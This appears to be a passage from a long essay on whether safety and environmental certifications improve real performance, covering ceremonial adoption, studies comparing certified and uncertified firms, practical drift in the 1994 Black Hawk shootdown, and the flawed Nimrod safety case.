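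A degree can be useful to an employer even if the student learned nothing, because finishing one takes some ability and persistence. The same could be true of safety certificates. A firm that can assemble a year of consistent records by a deadline has some ability to organize itself, and a chaotic one might fail. How useful the certificate is as evidence depends on how easily a firm can buy the preparation. Unlike a student, who has to sit her own exam, a plant can hire a consultant to write the manual and organize the records. Researchers would need performance data, not just interviews, to determine whether certified firms are nonetheless better than others.

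### Where the system did some good

Boiral's research criticizes ceremonial compliance, but his 2007 study of ISO 14001 also found that organizations that complied rigorously often made real technical and administrative improvements. Somebody has to walk around the site and list what could leak, and a plant that had never made such a list may well discover a drain that leads to the river.

The same organization could make real improvements and also do some things only for the auditor. Some changes last without further effort. A wall built around a storage tank before the first audit will remain even if staff don't value ISO 14001, whereas someone has to carry out a weekly test 52 times a year. Certification is therefore likely to leave behind better equipment and clearer responsibilities, but to do less for routines that depend on continued attention. The interview studies were not designed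 to test this, but it would explain why people who describe the same system can disagree so much about whether it changed anything.

Some staff valued the system, including the quality enthusiasts in the 2003 interviews and most respondents to a British survey. In that survey, reported in *The case for ISO 9000*, Douglas, Coleman and Oddy (2003) questioned over 100 quality managers and representatives of certified organizations in manufacturing and services. Most were content with the standard's contribution to quality improvement and dismissed many of the usual criticisms. Douglas and his colleagues complained that too many earlier surveys had gone to managers with little or no day-to-day experience of the standard.

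The complaint about earlier surveys is reasonable, since a chief executive may know very little about how the forms get filled in. But quality managers' careers are the most closely tied to the system, so a survey of them alone will mostly reach enthusiasts. The survey and Boiral's interviews may well both be accurate about the people they reached. The quality manager finds the system useful because it gives her an overview and some authority, while the technician sees it as another form to fill in. Somebody would have to inspect the pump to find out which of them is right about it.

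Practitioners disagree about safety audits too. *Internal auditing of process safety*, by the consultancy Risktec, reports a survey on audits of how companies prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. A large majority of respondents believed that audits offered more than a site could get by assessing itself with some support, partly because auditors' probing uncovered major hazards the site had not known about. These are internal audits, with no certificate at stake, so staff have less reason to hide things from the auditor. Even so, respondents did not treat audits as a guarantee. Only about 30% agreed that a hypothetical major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed.

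The safety researcher Ben Hutchinson reached a less favourable finding. Bateman, who runs an online forum for the magazine *Safeguard*, summarizes it as showing that health and safety audits were poor at picking up the weak signals that precede a disaster and worked more as a source of comfort. The two views can be reconciled. An experienced auditor may well spot a large hazard that the site's own people have stopped seeing, such as a storage tank next to a furnace, but a pump that nobody has started since spring is much harder to notice, especially if all its forms are in order.

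### How much weight the interviews can bear

These studies do not show how common the behaviour is. Boiral's three groups describe the attitudes of almost 50 people, and the number in each group is no guide to their share of all employees in certified firms. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way for a share near one half, and this sample was not random because people chose to take part. Someone with a grievance about paperwork has more reason to talk about ISO 9000 than someone who has never thought about it.

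Holding the interviews away from the workplace freed people from having to defend their employer, as intended, but it also meant the researcher could not check what they said against records, equipment or a colleague's account. Respondents describe audits from memory, and the frantic week before a visit is easier to remember than the forty quiet weeks in which a technician may have done her job properly, so they may overstate how often procedures are neglected. Few people volunteer that they falsified a record, however, so the most serious misconduct may be underreported.

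Fieldwork in Spain partly answers the objection about memory. In *Internalization of ISO 9000*, Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011) sought to define how to recognize a firm that had really absorbed the standard. He supplemented 65 interviews with intensive participant observation, including 139 direct consultations in the field, and analysed 240 documents, so he did not have to rely only on what people said about their work. *An empirical study on the ceremonial adoption of ISO 9000 in Basque organizations*, also by Heras-Saizarbitoria, reports that eight organizations that had long held the standard tended to adopt it ceremonially, more because of internal conditions than outside pressure. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* reaches the same conclusion from 65 interviews in eight Spanish firms. The matching numbers suggest that all three publications draw on the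 same round of fieldwork. If so, they count as one independent confirmation of the Canadian findings, not three.

Practitioners have also questioned the reliability of China's many ISO 9001 certificates. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019) examined those doubts by interviewing 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors. Consultants and auditors are useful sources because they have seen inside many firms, while an employee may know only one or two. But they are recalling their own cases, and a consultant is more likely to remember a client who filled in a year of forms over a weekend than one whose forms were correct.

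## Whether certified firms perform better

The interviews do not show whether certified firms injure fewer people or release less waste than uncertified firms. Researchers have compared the performance of certified and uncertified firms for ISO 14001, ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard that preceded ISO 45001. Some found no difference, while one group estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by a fifth.

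### What goes into an average difference

Suppose there are 100 certified chemical plants and 100 uncertified ones that are otherwise alike. Each uncertified plant has 10 injuries a year. A certified plant that uses its safety management system has 8, or 20% fewer, while one that has adopted the system only symbolically still has 10. If half the certified plants are symbolic adopters, the certified group averages 9 injuries per plant, 10% fewer than the uncertified group. If 80 of them are, the average is 9.6, only 4% fewer, even though the system still reduces injuries by 20% at the plants that use it.

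More generally:

observed difference = (1 − s)Δ + prior difference

Here s is the share of symbolic adopters among the certified firms, and Δ is the effect of real implementation. The prior difference is the gap that existed before any firm was certified. It can be large because firms choose whether to seek a certificate, which researchers call the selection problem. A plant that is already safe has less to change before the audit, so it may be more likely to apply. The prior difference can also be negative, for instance if plants with bad records want a certificate to reassure customers.

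| Share of symbolic adopters (s) | Effect of real implementation (Δ) | Prior difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The certificate looks as good in the last row, where no certified plant uses its system, as in the first row, where half do. A researcher who sees only the 10% can't tell these cases apart.

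The formula is simplified to treat symbolic adopters as gaining nothing and all the others as gaining the same amount, although most firms probably fall in between. Adding percentages is only approximately right, but the error is small for differences of this size.

Mixing the two kinds of adopter also makes an effect harder to detect. The number of plants needed to detect a difference reliably grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference. If 100 plants are enough for a 20% difference, a 10% difference takes about 400 and a 4% difference about 2,500. A study can therefore easily find no significant difference even when the standard works well wherever people follow it.

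### Measuring use and measuring results

Researchers need a way to identify symbolic adopters without observing them directly. In *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2008) surveyed facilities to measure how far they had integrated the standard into their daily operations. The survey asked how much managers had taken part in designing the environmental management system, how much employees had been involved, and whether using the system had become routine. Only the last question is about daily work. A plant that involved its managers and employees in the first year but has ignored the system since could still get a middling score.

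Another approach is to look at upkeep. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001. Ferrón Vílchez describes the low-quality implementers as those that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. Upkeep is a sensible measure because it tends to lapse between audits, but a quality manager can update a manual every year even if no technician uses it.

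*Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance* (Ferrón-Vílchez, 2016) counts how many of five environmental impacts a firm regularly monitored: natural resource use, solid waste, wastewater, local or regional air pollution, and global pollutants such as greenhouse gases. It classes a certified firm that monitored two or fewer as a symbolic adopter. This count is easy to obtain but could misclassify a small workshop that produces hardly any wastewater or air pollution and so has no reason to monitor them.

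Results are also hard to measure. Emissions in tons are comparable only within an industry, since a foundry and an electronics assembler release different substances. Yin and Schmeidler planned to use the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government register of chemical releases, but most respondents left their registration number blank, so they used managers' own ratings of how much their facility had improved in ten areas, from permit violations to emergency preparedness.

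A firm's recorded compliance with the law depends partly on how often someone checks. The firms in the 2016 study received between 0 and 55 visits from environmental inspectors over three years. A firm with no visits will probably have few recorded violations, however it treats its waste.

Injuries are easier to count and matter more directly for safety, but employers usually keep the records. A new safety system may encourage workers to report injuries they used to ignore, so recorded injuries can rise even as a plant gets safer. Pressure to show good figures can instead discourage reporting.

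### Differences among certified firms

Yin and Schmeidler sent their survey to 3,196 holders of ISO 14001 certificates in the United States in 2005 and 2006. About 13% replied, and 356 responses were complete enough to use. About 40% of the facilities said they had integrated the standard into their daily operations to a large or very large extent. About 32% said they had done so only to a medium extent or less, including almost 11% that reported little or no effort. The true share of neglected systems could be higher, because the respondents were environmental managers, who tend to speak well of the systems they run, and managers who neglect their systems may have been less likely to answer.

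Facilities that had integrated the standard more fully reported greater improvement. Each extra point on the five-point integration scale was associated with 0.20 points more improvement, also on a five-point scale, after controlling for industry, size, years since certification and other factors. According to the paper, moving from low to high integration would raise a typical facility from the middle of the ranking to the 70th percentile. The effect is noticeable, but the whole model explains only about a fifth of the variation in reported improvement.

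The survey also covered clear targets and performance indicators, which ISO 14001 leaves largely up to the firm. A one-point rise in their use was associated with 0.30 points more improvement and 0.50 points more credit given to the certificate for that improvement. The second result is partly circular, because respondents rated how far the organization had improved its targets and indicators "through ISO 14001 certification". A manager who likes the standard would probably give high marks both there and on the credit given to the certificate. The authors found no statistical sign that the answers reflected one common attitude, but their test can't remove an overlap in the wording of the questions.

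Every survey respondent was certified, so the survey can show that certificate holders differ from one another, but not whether they perform better or worse than uncertified firms. Aravind and Christmann included uncertified facilities and found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities with low-quality implementation also did not differ significantly from uncertified ones, but those with high-quality implementation performed better.

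One would expect this pattern from the formula if many certified facilities were symbolic adopters, but it does not prove that good implementation caused the better results. A well-run facility with competent engineers may both maintain its system carefully and pollute less, and it might have polluted less without the system. Dividing certified firms by quality of implementation helps separate symbolic adopters from the rest, but it may make the selection problem worse because it compares the best certified facilities with uncertified ones of every kind.

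Ferrón-Vílchez analysed 1,214 manufacturing firms in seven countries, with one production facility each, using a 2003 survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. She sorted the firms into four profiles by whether they were certified and whether they monitored many or few environmental impacts. Of the 277 certified firms, 100 monitored few impacts, so s was about 0.36 by this measure.

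The study estimated how likely firms were to report that each of the five impacts had fallen per unit of output over three years. Compared with uncertified firms with narrow monitoring, certified firms with broad monitoring were significantly more likely to report reductions in all five areas, while symbolic adopters were not significantly more likely to in any. If an uncertified firm with narrow monitoring had a 30% chance of reporting that it used fewer natural resources, the paper's coefficients imply a chance of about 78% for a similar certified firm with broad monitoring, 60% for an uncertified firm with broad monitoring, and 23% for a symbolic adopter.

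Uncertified firms that monitored many impacts also reported significant reductions in all five areas, so much of the benefit seems to come from the monitoring itself. Among firms that monitored many impacts, certified firms reported larger reductions than uncertified ones in four of the five areas.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. A firm that doesn't measure its air emissions can't easily know whether they have fallen, so its manager may well answer "no change". Firms with narrow monitoring would then report fewer reductions even if actual emissions fell equally everywhere. The group of symbolic adopters is also small. For local air pollution, their estimated effect (0.535) was slightly larger than that of certified firms with broad monitoring (0.520), but only the second was statistically significant. The paper says the certified firms with broad monitoring did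 better than both other groups on air pollution too, but its coefficients contradict this. The simple averages are also puzzling, because the uncertified firms with narrow monitoring have the lowest score, and lower scores mean greater reductions according to the table's key. Either the key is wrong or the averages contradict the estimated effects.

Her other study, on 1,961 facilities from the same OECD survey, is weaker evidence. Ferrón Vílchez called a facility's behaviour symbolic if it had improved in no more than two of the five areas and its manager considered corporate image a very important reason for environmental practices. In her statistical model, such facilities had 1.69 times the odds of being certified, which the paper wrongly converts into a 62.84% increase in the probability of certification. More importantly, the symbolic pattern was less common among certified facilities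 (154 of 645, or 24%) than among uncertified ones (381 of 1,316, or 29%). The positive result appears only after the model accounts for size, country, and, separately, the two components of the symbolic measure (improvements and the importance of image), so it doesn't show that certified facilities are more often symbolic than others.

### Why the ISO 14001 studies disagree

Yin and Schmeidler reviewed earlier studies that compared certified and uncertified facilities. Much of the disagreement among those studies comes from differences in which facilities they compared the certified ones with.

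Some researchers compared certified facilities with all others, including those that had no environmental management system. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Kang, in a dissertation, found that a certified system improved environmental performance. Two other studies of this type reached the opposite conclusion.

Other studies compared certified systems only with uncertified ones, to see what the certificate itself adds. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) and three other studies in the review found that it added little beyond having a system. Two others found that firms with certified systems benefited more than firms with uncertified ones.

 

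Suppose a plant builds its first environmental management system to get certified, and its waste falls. The plant looks better than one with no system, but it may look no different from one that built the same system and never sought certification. Both comparisons are correct, but the first combines the effect of the certificate with the effect of everything the plant did to get it.

Many firms build their system to get the certificate. In Yin and Schmeidler's survey, about 60% of facilities had no system until a year or less before certification. These facilities gave the certificate more credit for their improvements than the other facilities did, but they did not report significantly more improvement.

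Differences in the share of certified firms that actually implement the procedures could account for some of the remaining disagreement. If implementation had an effect of 20%, and certified and uncertified firms did not differ beforehand, the average effect would fall to about 18% if the 11% of facilities that admitted to little or no effort got no benefit. It would fall to about 13% if the 36% of certified firms with narrow monitoring got none. Samples from different countries, industries and years could easily differ by more than this, and the prior differences between certified and uncertified firms could vary too.

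### ISO 9001 and injuries

ISO 9001 is a quality standard, but it could reduce injuries as a by-product, since a badly controlled process can produce both faulty parts and accidents. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined this possibility in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California.

Matching can reduce the difference that existed between adopters and non-adopters before adoption. Researchers use each company's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then compare adopters with non-adopters that were about equally likely to do so. Levine and Toffel included injury costs over the previous two years among these characteristics to avoid simply comparing careful companies with careless ones.

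Injury rates fell slightly among companies that adopted ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not. The companies may have prevented mainly minor injuries, or costs may vary too much for a small change to show. In the data used for matching, annual injury costs averaged about $8,000 per company, but the highest figure was nearly $28 million. Part of that spread comes from company size, but a few serious accidents can also cost more than many small ones.

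The business results were much clearer. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that legitimacy brings in resources, although better management would produce the same pattern. In Ferrón-Vílchez's data on ISO 14001, only the certified firms with broad monitoring were significantly more likely to report a profit than uncertified firms with narrow monitoring. The symbolic adopters were not, which is some evidence against the idea that certification makes firms more profitable whether or not anyone uses the system.

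*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compares countries instead of companies. Across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, a 1% increase in the number of ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in the occupational injury rate. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would have an injury rate about 3% lower. The association was stronger where the law protected workers less. However, national figures can't show whether injuries fell at the certified firms, and yearly certificate totals are unreliable.

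### OHSAS 18001 and injuries

The study most relevant to safety is *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which examines a standard meant to prevent injuries. It combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. According to the certification company BSI, the study includes roughly 300 certified workplaces.

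OHSAS 18001 is also a management system standard, so it sets no maximum number of injuries. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether certified workplaces were safer and, if so, whether certification had made them safer.

The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison after certification would have overstated the standard's benefit.

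To remove it, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 10 injuries a year. Injuries fall to 9 at the uncertified workplaces, perhaps because machines in the industry have become safer, and to 7.2 at the certified ones. The certified workplaces have 28% fewer injuries than before, but only 20% fewer than the 9 they would probably have had without certification.

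These invented numbers give the same result as the study, which estimated that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%. Cases in which the employer had to transfer the worker to another job or restrict her duties fell by 24%.

The study can't entirely rule out that certified employers recorded fewer of their injuries, but BSI reports reductions of similar size for cases of different severity. If employers were hiding injuries, one would expect a larger fall in minor cases, because a cut finger is easier to leave out than a broken leg. Job transfers and restrictions also fell, which counts against a common suspicion that employers give injured workers light duties to make their cases look less serious. That practice would have increased the number of transfers and restrictions.

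A harder problem is that something else may have changed at the same time as certification. A company might appoint a new plant manager who buys better machine guards and applies for a certificate in the same year. The guards would prevent injuries with or without the certificate, but the method would count the whole improvement as an effect of certification. BSI, which sells certificates, says the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard leads to safer workplaces. That claim is too strong, because certificates were not assigned at random. Still, the study is better evidence than any of the surveys on ISO 14001, because it follows workplaces over time and doesn't rely on managers' opinions of their own systems.

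The result also limits how common symbolic adoption could have been among these workplaces. The 20% is an average over all of them, so it corresponds to (1 − s)Δ in the formula. If a third of the workplaces were symbolic adopters, the others must have reduced their injuries by about 30%. If 60% were, the reduction must have been 50%. A management system is unlikely to do much more than that, so purely symbolic adopters were probably a minority, or at most a small majority. This reasoning depends on the 20% being right, and it applies only to this standard and these American workplaces.

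Viswanathan and her colleagues regard the finding as promising for ISO 45001, which builds on OHSAS 18001. According to the certification company Bureau Veritas, the newer standard also covers psychological dangers such as burnout and gives workers a role in identifying hazards. *Enhancing OSH Performance*, a study of ISO 45001 itself, used data from 100 organizations and found lower injury rates and fewer deaths among the certified ones. This agrees with the earlier result, but some of the difference may predate certification, and the OHSAS 18001 study gives good reason to expect that.

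### What a buyer can infer from a certificate

A buyer looking for a safe supplier doesn't need to know why certified workplaces are safer. If safe firms are more likely to seek certificates, a certificate helps the buyer find them even if it hasn't made them any safer. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory does need to know the reason, because if certified firms were already safer before they were certified, requiring careless firms to get certificates may not make them safer.

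The difference that existed between certified and uncertified firms before certification will shrink once every customer insists on a certificate, so a figure from a period when few firms had one may be too optimistic about how much better certified firms perform.

The evidence supports some confidence in the average workplace certified to OHSAS 18001, but much less in the average one certified to ISO 14001, because the ISO 14001 comparisons conflict and the certified firms that did best were those that monitored their impacts or maintained their systems. A buyer usually can't tell from the certificate whether a firm does either.

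Even a reliable average difference between certified and uncertified firms is weak evidence about any one supplier. Suppose uncertified plants average 10 injuries a year and certified ones average 8, and that individual plants in both groups typically differ from their group's average by about 4. If a buyer picks one plant at random from each group, the certified one will be safer about 64% of the time. If certified plants averaged only 4% fewer injuries, that figure would fall to about 53%.

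A company with 500 suppliers can benefit from the average, since its good and bad picks will partly cancel out. A town next to a chemical plant depends on that one plant, and it also worries about rarer events, such as a spill. Injury statistics consist largely of falls, cuts and strains, which happen often enough to count. A plant can reduce all of these by a fifth while its emergency pump remains broken, and the figures will not show the fault until there is a spill.

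## How engineers drift away from written procedures

A pump can stay broken while its paperwork looks correct, even if everyone at the plant wanted the certificate for its stated purpose. Each person makes small adjustments that seem sensible at the time, nobody tracks their combined effect, and eventually the manual no longer matches anyone's work. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, introduced the term "practical drift" for this in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and used it to explain how American fighter pilots came to kill people on their own side.

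### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The United States and its allies had set up the zone after the 1991 Gulf War to protect the Kurds. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft, were directing air traffic. The fighter pilots came across two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds", according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The pilots shot both down, killing all 26 people on board.

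The military had several safeguards against this, which Pentagon officials listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*. Pilots due to fly in the same zone were supposed to meet the day before, they had four means of radio contact, and a fighter pilot could look at an aircraft before firing.

The day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopter flight. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the AWACS controller therefore had nothing to pass on to the F-15 pilots, who did not know that any friendly helicopters were there. But in July 1994 the New York Times, citing a classified Pentagon document, reported that some controllers on the same aircraft knew the helicopters were American (reprinted in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq*). Military and civilian investigators spent almost two years on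 the case and, Snook writes, found no culprit and no smoking gun.

### How the rules came apart

Snook explains the accident in four stages, defined by how much the organization's parts depend on each other at the time and whether people follow the common rules or do what their own task requires.

In 1991, planners had to design for the worst case, an Iraqi attack while many allied aircraft shared the same sky, so they wrote rules to coordinate all the crews. Fighters had to sweep the zone with radar before any other aircraft went in. Inside the zone, all crews had to use one radio frequency and set one code on their transponders, the devices that answer a radar signal and identify an aircraft as friendly.

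The worst case didn't happen, and month after month crews flew their missions and went home. The Army's helicopters rarely had to work with the Air Force's fighters, so a crew could now miss a step without consequence. The full rules still applied, but following them seemed to take more effort than it was worth. A helicopter crew taking officials to Kurdish villages, on a schedule that might change at short notice, had little patience for waiting for fighters it never otherwise met.

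Helicopters began entering the zone before the fighters had swept it. Their crews kept using the radio frequency and transponder code meant for flights outside the zone, and controllers stopped telling them to switch. Controllers also paid little attention to a helicopter once it had dropped behind a mountain, where radar could not track it. These shortcuts made the daily work easier and did no visible harm for nearly three years. But each group knew only its own shortcuts and assumed that the others were still following the rules. The F-15 pilots believed that they were always the first to enter, so they regarded any aircraft already in the zone as suspect.

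On 14 April the groups suddenly depended on each other again. The fighter pilots found two slow aircraft where they expected none. The transponders didn't return the expected code, the helicopter crews were listening on another frequency, and the controllers gave no warning. The pilots had only a visual check left, which they made in a fast pass and got wrong. They fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

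Skipping the Monday pump test at the chemical plant is harmless as long as nobody needs the pump. It becomes dangerous when a control room operator who has never met the technician sends a spill toward the holding tank because he read in the manual that she tests the pump every week.

After a failure, organizations usually write more rules. Snook thinks this starts another round of drift, because stricter rules are even more of a burden once things are quiet again. He also questions his own metaphor in his book's last chapter, where a heading asks whether drift is really "sailing". That is arguably the better word for the individual crews, since each was acting deliberately and only the group as a whole was drifting apart.

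Snook worked backwards from a single disaster. A similarly close study of any large organization would find departures from procedure, most of which never lead to an accident. Without a comparison group of units that drifted just as far and came to no harm, his theory can explain how a gap opens but cannot predict which gaps will lead to deaths. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, put less weight on the crews' habits and attribute the same accident to inadequate control over safety at every level of the organization. Both accounts could be true, but theirs also raises the question of why no commander had learned in three years that the helicopters were using the wrong code.

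### Pressure from cost and workload

Departures from procedure tend to make work less safe, though some would make it safer if they were random. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this tendency in a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*.

Rasmussen pictured daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for it to be done faster and at lower cost, and employees move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do it. Both movements lead toward the accident boundary. People notice the budget and their own tiredness every day, but may not find out where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

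Backup safeguards make this drift even harder to see. If a plant has a pump, an alarm and a wall around the tank, a technician who neglects the pump sees no effect because the alarm and the wall still work. The electrician can neglect the alarm for the same reason, and each then relies on equipment that the other is not maintaining.

Experience does little to correct unsafe habits when the danger is rare. If a skipped pump test has a 1 in 500 chance of mattering in any given week, about 90% of technicians who skip every test for a year will see nothing go wrong, and they would conclude that the test was a waste of time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one week when skipping the test matters is about 65%.

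*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, argues that organizations tend not to value maintenance or include it in their risk models. It counts following procedures that seem unnecessary as maintenance. An engineer who calculates how often a pump will fail normally assumes that somebody is testing the pump.

Rasmussen's model is qualitative and hard to test, because nobody can measure how far a plant is from the accident boundary. It does suggest looking for drift in tasks that take time or money and can be skipped without visible effect.

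### When breaking the rule is safer

Whether drift is a problem depends partly on what rules are for. In a 2013 review of research on safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys found two views of such rules, which *Developing safety cooperation* summarizes as a top-down, rational approach and a bottom-up, constructive one.

In the top-down view, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance and write it down. The rule limits what workers may do, and supervisors should treat any departure as a violation and stop it. In the bottom-up view, no author can foresee every situation, so the rule is a resource that skilled people adapt to the job in front of them, and their skill includes knowing when it doesn't fit.

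The top-down view suits beginners and tasks whose dangers the worker can't see, while the bottom-up view suits experienced people doing varied work. Hale and Borys wanted to combine them by having managers watch for departures and use what they learn to improve the rules. That would turn some drift into useful information, but only if workers can admit to it without being punished.

Departing from a procedure is safer when following it would cause the harm it was meant to prevent and there is no time to ask. When the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure was for men to wait in the accommodation block for helicopters, but the helicopters could not land. Many who waited there died from the smoke, while others survived by making their own way down to the sea.

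Even in an emergency, someone who breaks a rule needs to know what it protects against, or she may remove a protection without replacing it. She also has to consider who is relying on her to follow the rule, and tell them if she can. US aviation law similarly lets a pilot break the flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires, and the pilot must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks.

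The Black Hawk crews were skilled, and their adaptations suited their own missions, but the crews were not responding to an emergency, and other people were relying on the rules they had dropped. Most drift is similar. A technician who skips the pump test because Mondays are busy has not noticed anything about the pump that makes the test a bad idea.

### Work that shows safety and work that produces it

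People can also drift in where they put their effort. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines "safety work" as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the "safety of work" as the outcome, that people don't get hurt. The paper argues that safety work is mainly a performance, not behaviour directed at a goal. This work may help prevent injuries, but people also do it for other reasons.

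The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, as when a manager opens a meeting with a reminder about helmets. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets up rules and gets people to follow them. Physical safety work changes the workplace itself. At a chemical plant, replacing a stuck valve is physical safety work, writing a test procedure is administrative, and showing an auditor the completed forms is demonstrated.

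All four take time from the same people, which is one way the first three can crowd out the last. A safety manager who spends the week preparing evidence for a customer can't spend it looking at pumps. The evidence may also reassure her superiors enough that they stop asking about the pumps. Forms accumulate because a manager who abolishes one will look negligent if an accident follows, but nobody is likely to blame him for keeping a useless one. A technician who has filled in thirty pointless forms may not notice that the next one matters, and Provan (2020) warned in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* that such procedures and documents can even increase risk by giving people negative beliefs and attitudes.

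Observations of safety professionals at work support part of this. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. Physical safety work was difficult for them within their organizations, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. They often could not name an objective for their own tasks. Because an ethnography covers only a few people, it can't show how common this is. A less worrying explanation is that engineers and maintenance staff do most of the physical work and leave the documents to the safety department.

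The post that lists the four kinds also objects to them, arguing that safety is really about helping people tackle risk. A more practical problem is that one task can belong to several kinds, as when a form that makes the technician read the pressure gauge both produces evidence and tests the pump. Rae and Provan don't measure how much safety work is wasted, and the American workplaces whose injuries fell after OHSAS 18001 certification presumably did a lot of paperwork in the process. Kroll and colleagues describe the danger more narrowly, as people carrying out the actions of risk management for their own sake.

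### The Nimrod safety case

The British military spent nearly four years on a document meant to find the hazards of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance plane that already had a fatal hazard. Nimrod XV230 had been in service since October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire and exploded after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the broader causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

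A duct carrying hot air ran through a bay next to a fuel tank. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Fuel that reached the bay could touch pipes at around 400 degrees, and the crew could not reach a fire there. The Review concluded that the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling.

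In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the Nimrod accident a "pure technical failure". *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, concludes from his findings that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that let the fuel out and the hot duct both worked as designed. Inspecting individual parts would not have found the problem, but a safety case should have, because it covers the whole system.

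#### Producing the document

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for all military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, a group in the Ministry of Defence, did the third and last, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely, but according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the ministry's own team did the last phase.

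None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They could have corrected several of its errors. According to the safety case, the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. The safety case also counted on fire detection and suppression in the affected area, which had neither, and on hot-pipe insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.

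The estimated rate of fuel leaks from couplings was one per million flying hours. *MASSC Issue 3* compares this with the service records, which showed about 30 leaks a year from couplings in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, a leak a fortnight would require 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously. The manual describes the estimate as far too optimistic even if it was for each coupling.

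#### Signing it off

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organizations the impression that it had finished the task. The Review's executive summary finds that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

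The project team could have found this out from BAE's reports, but it did not read them carefully. It had given the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it had not followed its own safety management plan. It then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but it never clarified its role. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting hadn't been adequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, so its approval gave the project team no information beyond what BAE had supplied.

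In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. The Review says this should have served as a warning.

#### Why so many people accepted it

The Nimrod Review blames a "general malaise". Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they thought they already knew.

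Thirty years without this fire was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If a hazard destroys one aircraft every 30 years on average, there is still a 37% chance that it will destroy none in a given 30 years. The aircraft had also gained permanent refuelling equipment about 20 years into its service, and the RAF used the fleet more heavily from the late 1990s, so the early years were a poor guide to the risk in 2004. People had also become used to fuel leaks. Haddon-Cave called this the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of risk that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The Review also notes similarities to the loss of Columbia.

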